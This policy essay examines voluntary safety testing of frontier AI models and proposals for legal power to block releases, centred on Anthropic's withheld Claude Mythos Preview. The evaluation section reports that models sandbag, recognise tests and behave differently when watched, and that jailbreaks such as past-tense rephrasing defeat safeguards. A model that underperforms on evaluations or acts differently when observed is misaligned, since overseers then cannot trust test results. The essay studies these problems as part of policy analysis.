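# Voluntary safety testing and the legal power to block the release of AI models

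## What it means to test a model, release it and block it

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and mostly decide for themselves what to do about the results. In the United States, Congress has not passed a law requiring these tests or anyone's approval before a release. Some people want a law that would let an official block a release. Others think voluntary testing already does the useful part of what such a law would do, and does it faster. Much of the disagreement is about what a test can establish and what anyone can still do about a model after its release.

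### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. It can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters about as well as any system can. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". That is clear enough for conversation, but a statute needs a definite threshold for which models it covers.

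Lawmakers have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to decide which models a rule covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives two thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, while the US AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, started at 10^26. A model between the two thresholds could therefore face the extra EU duties without falling under the US rules.

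Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think training compute is a poor proxy for danger and getting worse. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It performs better when given more time to compute an answer, but that computation isn't counted in the training total. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that same month. A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as computing gets cheaper, and after a few years it covers models that nobody would call frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company, with a trigger such as its annual spending on AI research. This would mostly replace one gap with another, because a small firm that found a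 way to build a dangerous model cheaply would fall below the spending threshold.

### What an evaluation measures

A pre-deployment evaluation is an attempt to find out, before release, what harm a model could help someone do and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. Developers and two government bodies run these evaluations.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date to 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding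 Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI was originally called the AI Safety Institute, and by late October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) covers the September order that told federal agencies to stop saying "AI".

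The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, describes itself as a research organisation and tests leading models before and after release so that governments understand the risks. It dates from 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In July 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, as part of the reorganisation set out in *Machinery of Government changes*.

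The British institute has £66 million a year, and CAISI has $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers CAISI's budget too small to assess models reliably. Neither body issues licences. Sexton bases much of his case for mandatory vetting on the fact that developers can stop cooperating with CAISI.

A model on sale refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester can learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have complied. NIST reports that developers therefore often give CAISI versions with safeguards weakened or removed. The tester then looks for "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what they already know.

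One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with CAISI. Its 600 questions cover topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same procedure can yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about two thirds, according to FedScoop. Models that flagged a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway, and their willingness to answer did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit as the researchers had expected. Scale keeps the questions secret because models tend to get inflated scores on tests that circulate widely.

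Testers known as red-teamers measure the strength of a model's safeguards by attacking them. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round the model's safety rules. The AI Security Institute's red-teamers needed minutes to find one in one generation of models and several hours in the next, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The tests therefore measure how many hours of skilled work it takes to get past the safeguards, and somebody has to decide how many hours are enough.

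Reported rates need the same care. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7 per cent chance of success. A developer could then truthfully report that its safeguards stop 93 attacks in 100, even though an attacker who tried ten times would succeed about half the time.

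### What a pass leaves open

Even if a model passes every test, the tests may have measured the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues point out that many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer using shortcuts, so the score overstates its skill. Safety testers worry more about the opposite error, a score that understates the skill. Researchers have observed models underperforming during evaluations, which they call sandbagging, and some frontier systems now recognise a test and behave differently because of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Because the model so often remarked that it was probably being tested, Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of how closely the model's behaviour matched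 its makers' intentions.

A model that behaves safely in tests may also behave differently in ordinary use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Testers also can't think of everything, and putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get round safety training.

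One remedy is to make the test look more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes real conversations with earlier models, strips out identifying details, has the new model write the next reply, and audits that reply. Testers do not have to guess the failure in advance, because the situations come from real users. The method works least well when a model uses tools, since the tester may have to rebuild the files and websites that the tools acted on. It is also limited as a guide to release decisions, because the old conversations cannot show people using a dangerous ability that earlier models lacked. The developer holds the best store of conversations, so an outside examiner depends on the company for them.

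Failing a safety test is much stronger evidence than passing one. If a model writes a working cyberattack in the laboratory, it is able to write one. If it doesn't, it may be unable to, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may have detected the test. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out through testing that their new models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. Those developers interpreted an inconclusive result cautiously, but another company, afraid of losing customers to a faster rival, could take the same result as permission, and the test would not settle which of them was right.

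### Hosted models, open weights and internal use

The consequences of mistakenly passing a model depend on how the developer releases it. Most of the best-known models run as a hosted service. Users send requests over the internet, and the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on machines the company controls. The company can watch for misuse, close accounts, fix a safeguard for all users at once, or switch the model off.

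With open weights, the developer publishes those numbers, and anyone can download and run them. Bengio and colleagues list several advantages: researchers can study the model, small firms can adapt it to minority languages or legal drafting, and users can keep sensitive data on their own computers. But users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down a file, which stops casual users but does little against a determined one who already has a copy. An order to withdraw such a model would come too late, so any decision to block it has to be made before publication. The test also has to be harder, because the examiner must assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

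Open weights also limit what blocking a hosted model can achieve. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. Where that holds, blocking a hosted model only delays, perhaps by months, the release of a comparable model that anyone can download. The delay may still be well worth having, because defenders could use it to repair software.

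Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model it has not released and may never release. Leading companies have internal systems that are more capable than any they sell, and a rule that takes effect at release does not cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous traits, if they arise, are likely to arise during training, and they want regulators to examine a developer's whole conduct, including how it guards against sabotage by insiders. An unreleased model's weights can also be stolen, which amounts to an open release that nobody approved, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. CAISI has examined unreleased models, but only with their developers' permission.

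### The ladder of legal powers

A developer may voluntarily hold a model back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Many developers have also published a safety framework, a policy stating which test results call for which safeguards and which mean the model should not be released. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that issued or updated one in 2025. A framework is a voluntary commitment that the company can change, unless a statute makes it binding. Laws can restrict developers further, to varying degrees.

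| Legal power | Example |
|---|---|
| Duty to publish a policy | California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. |
| Duty to report incidents | New York's RAISE Act will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. |
| Duty to test or undergo an audit | Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. |
| Power to order corrections | Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk. |
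| Power to delay or forbid release | The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, as Sexton describes it. |
| Power to order withdrawal | A US export-control order of 12 June 2026 led to the worldwide suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. |

Publication, incident reports and audits produce information that may embarrass a developer into waiting, but the company still decides whether to release the model. Once an official can order corrections, the official can override the developer's judgment of what is safe enough. In Europe that is a recent change. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing from February, gave 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission's enforcement powers would begin.

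Blocking power, the authority to delay, forbid or reverse a release against the developer's will, also differs from licensing. Under a licensing rule, the developer can't release a model until an authority approves it, so a slow or understaffed authority stops releases by doing nothing. If an official only has the power to intervene, the release goes ahead unless the official acts. Which default a law adopts matters a good deal to anyone who doubts the government's competence. Sexton complains that the FRONTIER Act grants emergency powers but never requires anyone to judge before launch whether a model should be released.

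BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) makes a distinction that applies at every level of the ladder. Review lets government and industry exchange information and spot risks, while accountability requires standards, independent evaluation and some way of checking conduct against promises. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in concluding that independent self-regulation can supply what is missing. The distinction holds regardless, because a company can let officials test a model for weeks and remain free to ignore everything they find.

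### Five questions for every case

Whether a company holds back its own model or a government orders it to, the same five questions bring out how the decision works.

1. Who decides? It may be the developer, an official, or an independent verification organisation, a private auditor that the government has approved. Sexton sees a danger in each alternative to the developer: a White House could use the power for reasons other than safety, and auditors who take their fees from the laboratories could become rubber stamps.

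2. By what standard? Some developers judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models already pose. That sounds reasonable for any one model, yet, as Bengio and colleagues warn, a series of small and individually acceptable additions can amount to a large one.

3. On what evidence? The developer knows what went into the training and what its internal tests showed. An outsider may have had the model for a few days, with its safeguards on.

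4. What happens if the company refuses? Under a voluntary agreement, the testing ends. Under a statute there may be a fine, which a rich company can treat as a cost, or an injunction, a court order that a judge can enforce by punishing contempt.

5. Who reviews the decision? A developer that an official has wrongly blocked needs a court or some other body to hear it quickly, because companies bring out new frontier models every few months and a victory after a year may be worth nothing. A wrong decision to publish open weights is worse placed still, since no later ruling can bring them back.

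## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer withholds its own model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, announced a model that it would not sell to the public. Claude Mythos Preview was so good at breaking into computers that Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi names one precedent, GPT-2, which OpenAI initially withheld as a general precaution because it did not know what effect the model would have. Anthropic made its own decision to withhold Mythos, with a month of test results to draw on.

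### What the tests found

To attack software, an attacker usually finds a vulnerability, which is a mistake in the code, and then writes an exploit, which uses the mistake to make the software do something its owner never allowed. A vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about is called a "zero-day", because they have had no days to fix it. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, was good at finding vulnerabilities but could hardly ever exploit them.

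Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that had since been repaired. Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote 181 and got partway in 29 more attempts. The test was easier than a real attack, though. According to Anthropic's safety report on the model, the *System Card* (2026), the test copy of Firefox lacked the sandbox that normally keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws.

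To test whether the model could find zero-days, the researchers put it in an isolated environment with a program's source code, asked it in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. It found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and would have let an attacker crash a machine over the internet. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

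Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a developer trying to make a model better at programming may also make it better at breaking into computer systems. At publication, more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired, and the researchers couldn't describe those without helping attackers. They instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the findings, so that readers could later check that Anthropic had them in April.

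The British government's AI Security Institute provided an outside check in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulation, which centred on industrial equipment. Nobody was defending either network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

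Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found it mixed. On a combined index of about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit-writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, but they had also suddenly begun spending far more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

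### The decision and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February, after spending 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage the company's own systems. It had never taken this precaution with a model before. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the model's ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release it generally.

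Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not come from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to a footnote in the system card, the policy did not require the company to hold the model back. Anthropic assessed four threats under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, a model that acts against its makers' intentions, and the automation of research. The list does not include criminals using the model to break into computers, and Anthropic's overall finding was that catastrophic risks remained low. The company could therefore have put Mythos Preview on general sale without breaking its published promise, and nobody could have predicted from that promise that it would withhold the model.

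The card also describes problems with the testing. Anthropic found oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do, and it admits to relying more and more on subjective judgment. Part of the problem is that the model had become too capable for the tests. It solved every challenge Anthropic ran from Cybench, a standard set of hacking puzzles, in every trial. Anthropic also called it "alarming" that the world was heading for superhuman systems without stronger mechanisms to ensure safety across the industry. That view counts against citing Anthropic's restraint as proof that the present arrangement works.

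Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits pay for use of Anthropic's own model, so they presumably cost the company less than their face value.

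The project found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic had separately scanned over a thousand open-source projects and reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, of which 75 had been repaired. Many repairs were still within the usual 90-day period, but some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. On 2 June the company invited about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, to join. Their head start is limited, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

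Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of unauthorized users in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). One of them worked for a third-party contractor (Fortune, 2026). According to Tech Brew (2026), the group had access before CISA, the US agency that helps defend civilian networks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

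The users had gained access to the model but had not copied its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. But the leak shows how much the arrangement relied on vetting. To allow legitimate security work, Anthropic monitored its partners' requests for misuse but did not automatically block suspicious ones. If an outsider got in by the same route, the model might have helped with things that a public version would refuse.

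### The argument from unilateral restraint

*Just Security*, an American journal of law and policy, published the best-developed argument that a decision like Anthropic's is not enough. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* accepts that the company chose well. Its complaint is that the public had to depend on the choice. Set out as premises, with the third one largely implicit in the original, the argument runs:

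1. No authority could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model.
2. The next developer with a model like it may choose to release it.
3. A developer that releases such a model bears only part of the harm. Hospitals, banks, power companies and their customers bear the rest.
4. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.
5. With no legal standard to meet, the company decides how much risk is acceptable for everyone else.

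The essay concludes that governments need the power to pause a release. Regulators would test a model before its developer made it broadly available, and could block the release if the model crossed a threshold set in advance. The essay borrows its threshold, more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, from California's SB 53. The rules would not restrict training or internal testing. The essay compares the procedure to a bank stress test.

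Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, shares the worry about depending on whoever happens to be chief executive, but she doubts that relying on officials would solve the problem. The review the White House was then considering would have drawn on the intelligence agencies and executives from the companies under review. She would rather fund independent laboratories, at universities or nonprofits, that can test models and publish what they find.

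### The case for leaving the decision with developers

Daniel Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, draws the opposite lesson from the same events. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that no mandate was needed. Anthropic found the danger through its own testing and dealt with it, which he thinks one should expect from a company that knows its model better than anyone else and has a reputation and a business to protect. If a developer causes harm, he argues, the courts can make it pay damages. The industry then learns more about which abilities and design choices cause injury, and standards develop from that experience instead of an official's guesses. He admits that this is slower and messier than licensing, but thinks it adapts better.

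Lyons thinks a licence also protects the firms that already have one. Anthropic or OpenAI can absorb the cost of an approval process that would keep a start-up out of the market. He notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. Lyons does not doubt Altman's sincerity, but he adds that established firms have often welcomed regulation because it spares them competition.

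Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute is more worried about the officials. A government that can block a company's revenue can make demands of the company, and in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) thinks that it eventually will. The first condition for approval might be a guardrail against cyberattacks. A later administration might want a developer to explain why its model's output contradicts federal policy. He cites China as a warning, because a registration requirement there grew into a veto over model output. He would have developers give new models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, a few weeks before release under voluntary agreements.

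Supporters of mandatory vetting concede that it can be slow. Sexton acknowledges that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to reach a decision, and cites a sunscreen ingredient approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. An American veto also would not bind every developer. Katherine Forrest, a lawyer and former judge, remarks in *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (2026) that other models may already match Mythos Preview, and that some of them may be outside the United States. If such a model is free to download, attackers could use it regardless of which American models are licensed.

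### Where the premises hold

In early April it was nearly right to claim that no authority could have stopped a release, but by June that claim looked much weaker. At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving the model to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations. It was concerned about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that the two had only recently begun to repair their relations after Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its software. Anthropic answered that computing capacity was not a constraint and that it was still discussing new partners with the government, as quoted in Axios' *Washington has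 a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The larger expansion of 2 June followed several weeks of these talks.

This was only an objection, but an order soon followed. A directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports. The federal government therefore had a power it could use, but no law specified when officials should examine a model, what standard they should apply or how a developer could appeal. Sexton goes further and says that a standing government veto is already the status quo.

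That also weakens Loesel's reply, because the pressure he fears from a licensing authority occurred without one. A statute might make the pressure worse by giving officials a formal power, or it might make it easier to resist, because a company could argue that an official's demand falls outside the text. The effect would depend a good deal on how precisely Congress wrote the standard and how quickly a court would hear the company.

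Within weeks, OpenAI chose differently and put GPT-5.5 on general sale. The model was already available when the British institute found it comparable to Mythos Preview, as the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). It scored 71.4 per cent on the institute's expert tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No catastrophe followed, and sceptics took this as a sign that Anthropic had been too cautious.

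Part of the answer is that the comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to finish the industrial simulation. Epoch AI also found that the version Anthropic's partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. OpenAI therefore released a weaker model, and a few weeks without known incidents are weak evidence of safety in any case, since an intrusion can go unnoticed for months. Still, defenders of voluntary testing can fairly say that the two companies made different decisions about different models and that neither decision has been shown to be wrong. But Just Security's premise requires only that the choice can vary by company, as it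 did here.

How well reputation and lawsuits make up for the missing law depends on how large the harm could be, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $50 billion would earn $1 billion from a release that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so society would lose more than the company gains. But the release looks profitable to the company, because its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. Even this assumes the victims win in full. To do so, they would have to show that a criminal they may never identify had used this model and could not have managed with another.

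Lyons's argument is stronger for ordinary harms, because a company can pay for those and will want to avoid them. Withholding the model also helped Anthropic's reputation. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, mentions sceptics' suspicion that the warnings were a publicity stunt. If they were, caution was good for business, which tends to support Lyons. Concern for reputation would do less to restrain a developer that was short of money or had few customers who cared about safety.

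Published weights cannot be recalled, and the foreign laboratories that publish them are among the developers a US law would least easily reach. Just Security gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A veto that held back American models for a year while an equivalent circulated freely would disadvantage American users somewhat and add little safety. A veto of a few months that is used to repair software before rivals catch up, as Glasswing was, is easier to defend, provided the repairs get done.

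The replies do least to address the remaining premise, that the company sets the acceptable level of risk. Lyons is right that developers know their models best, although their advantage is smaller than he implies, because British officials measured the dangerous abilities of Mythos Preview themselves once they had access. But knowing how likely a harm is does not settle whether other people should have to run the risk. Anthropic said it would release models of this class once it had far stronger safeguards, but it did not say how strong they had to be, and it did not need any outsider's agreement.

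Even if a statute set the threshold at 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, applying it would require judgment. An official would have to use tests on an undefended network and a browser without its sandbox to forecast what thousands of strangers would do with the model, and two officials could disagree about the same results. But the official, unlike the developer, would have no revenue at stake and could be required to give reasons.

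The pause power that Just Security describes would also not have applied to much of the Mythos Preview case. It would take effect when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available, which Anthropic never wanted to do with Mythos Preview. It would not have covered the six weeks of internal use before the announcement, and it probably would not have covered the release to some 50 organisations from which the access leaked.

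### The comparison with medicines, cars and aircraft

Supporters of a veto often ask why AI should be treated more leniently than other dangerous products. Sexton says that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, but this is not quite true of cars. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall but does not approve new vehicles before they go on sale. This approach is reasonable, and it would suit a hosted AI model better than one whose weights are public, because the developer can switch a hosted model off.

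Drug regulation is closer to what Sexton wants. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and it cannot go ahead just because the agency has not responded. Drug companies pay for their trials and usually run them, although Hatheway cites drug trials as a case where society does not let companies evaluate their own risks. But the FDA can halt a trial it thinks unsafe, inspect trial sites and examine the underlying data, and the company has to convince the agency to approve the drug. A similar system for AI would leave most testing with developers but would no longer let them decide what counts as enough.

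Lyons thinks the analogy fails because a drug is a fixed chemical whose risks, however complicated, can be measured, while users can ask a language model for an almost unlimited variety of things. The British results give him some support. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name but clearly different abilities, and both did better when the testers let them compute for longer. Approval of the first version would have been little evidence about the second. A regulator would need to decide how much change requires a new review and how much computing a test must allow.

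But part of his argument works against him, because if even the developer cannot predict how its model will fail, its decision to release the model has no better basis than an official's certificate. A power to block also doesn't require anyone to certify that a model is safe. The official could block a model when testing has already demonstrated a danger, such as 181 working exploits, and let other models through without certifying that they are safe.

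Aviation is the most instructive comparison because its regulator had a statutory veto, and the veto failed. No airline may fly a new type of airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. Congress allows the agency to delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who know the aircraft and far outnumber the agency's engineers. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017 under this system.

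The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, and a faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger it. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch. Investigators for the House transportation committee later found that key FAA officials had not known about this change. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training, which then left MCAS out of its report. Two MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

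The FAA had the authority to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a repair the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, but the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA grounded the MAX only after the second crash, later than China and the European Union did, and then kept it out of service for 20 months.

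An AI regulator that worked mainly from developers' test results could go wrong in the same way. It would depend on developers to tell it about changes to their models, and its staff would find it hard to challenge companies that employ most of the people who understand the technology. Lyons could fairly cite the MAX as evidence that a government certificate may give false comfort. But Boeing's reputation, lawyers and superior knowledge of the aircraft, the restraints Lyons would rely on, did not prevent the crashes either. An order that Boeing had to obey eventually stopped the flights.

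## What developers have promised, and what they have done

American AI developers wrote most of the safety rules they follow. They have been making public promises about testing since 2023, long enough to compare those promises with what they have done.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. The companies promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to publish reports on what each significant new model could do. Nine more companies joined over the next year or so. None of the commitments required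 a company to hold back a model that did badly in its tests.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. On paper, this commits each company to block its own unsafe models, but the company also sets the thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite the framework.

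These promises had some lasting effects. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published by the AI news site Transformer, several people said that voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes in action. Some of the prototypes became law. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the developers' safety frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

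### Testing and reporting

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score how well sixteen companies had kept the eight White House commitments, based on what each company had publicly disclosed. In the published version of the study, OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and the average was 54 per cent. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. In the 2025 preprint, they averaged 17 per cent on that commitment, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

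The scores measure how much of its compliance each company let outsiders see. A company that scored zero for protecting its model weights could still have had excellent security and published nothing about it, and some secrecy about security is sensible. A low score is still a serious shortfall, because a promise that nobody can check gives the public little to rely on.

Safety reports have also come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, a short document on the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in late August. The company had already missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework.

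Google said the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both explanations may have been sincere. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, and a report on every minor version would be a waste of effort. But each company decided for itself what its promise covered, and nobody had the authority to overrule it. xAI never signed the White House commitments, though it did sign the Seoul ones.

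A report published on time can also rest on hurried testing. In April 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model, so its results may have understated what o3 could do. It added that testing abilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

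### Promises to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company wrote in the original text, which PC Gamer reproduced, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic later summed up the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

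Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, removed that language. It separates the safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." One of them is security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. The new version also dropped references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal category.

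Anthropic's old commitment to pause was weaker than many people had thought. Williams and Freund describe a footnote that worked as an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund fault it for not correcting that impression.

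OpenAI made a similar change a year earlier. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, it revised the framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

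Both companies were responding to the risk that a careful developer would stop while its rivals carried on. Anthropic argued that a solitary pause could leave the world less safe, because rivals would still release their models, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped would lose the money and advanced models it needed for safety research. Anthropic added that because crossing a threshold brought heavy burdens, it had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one.

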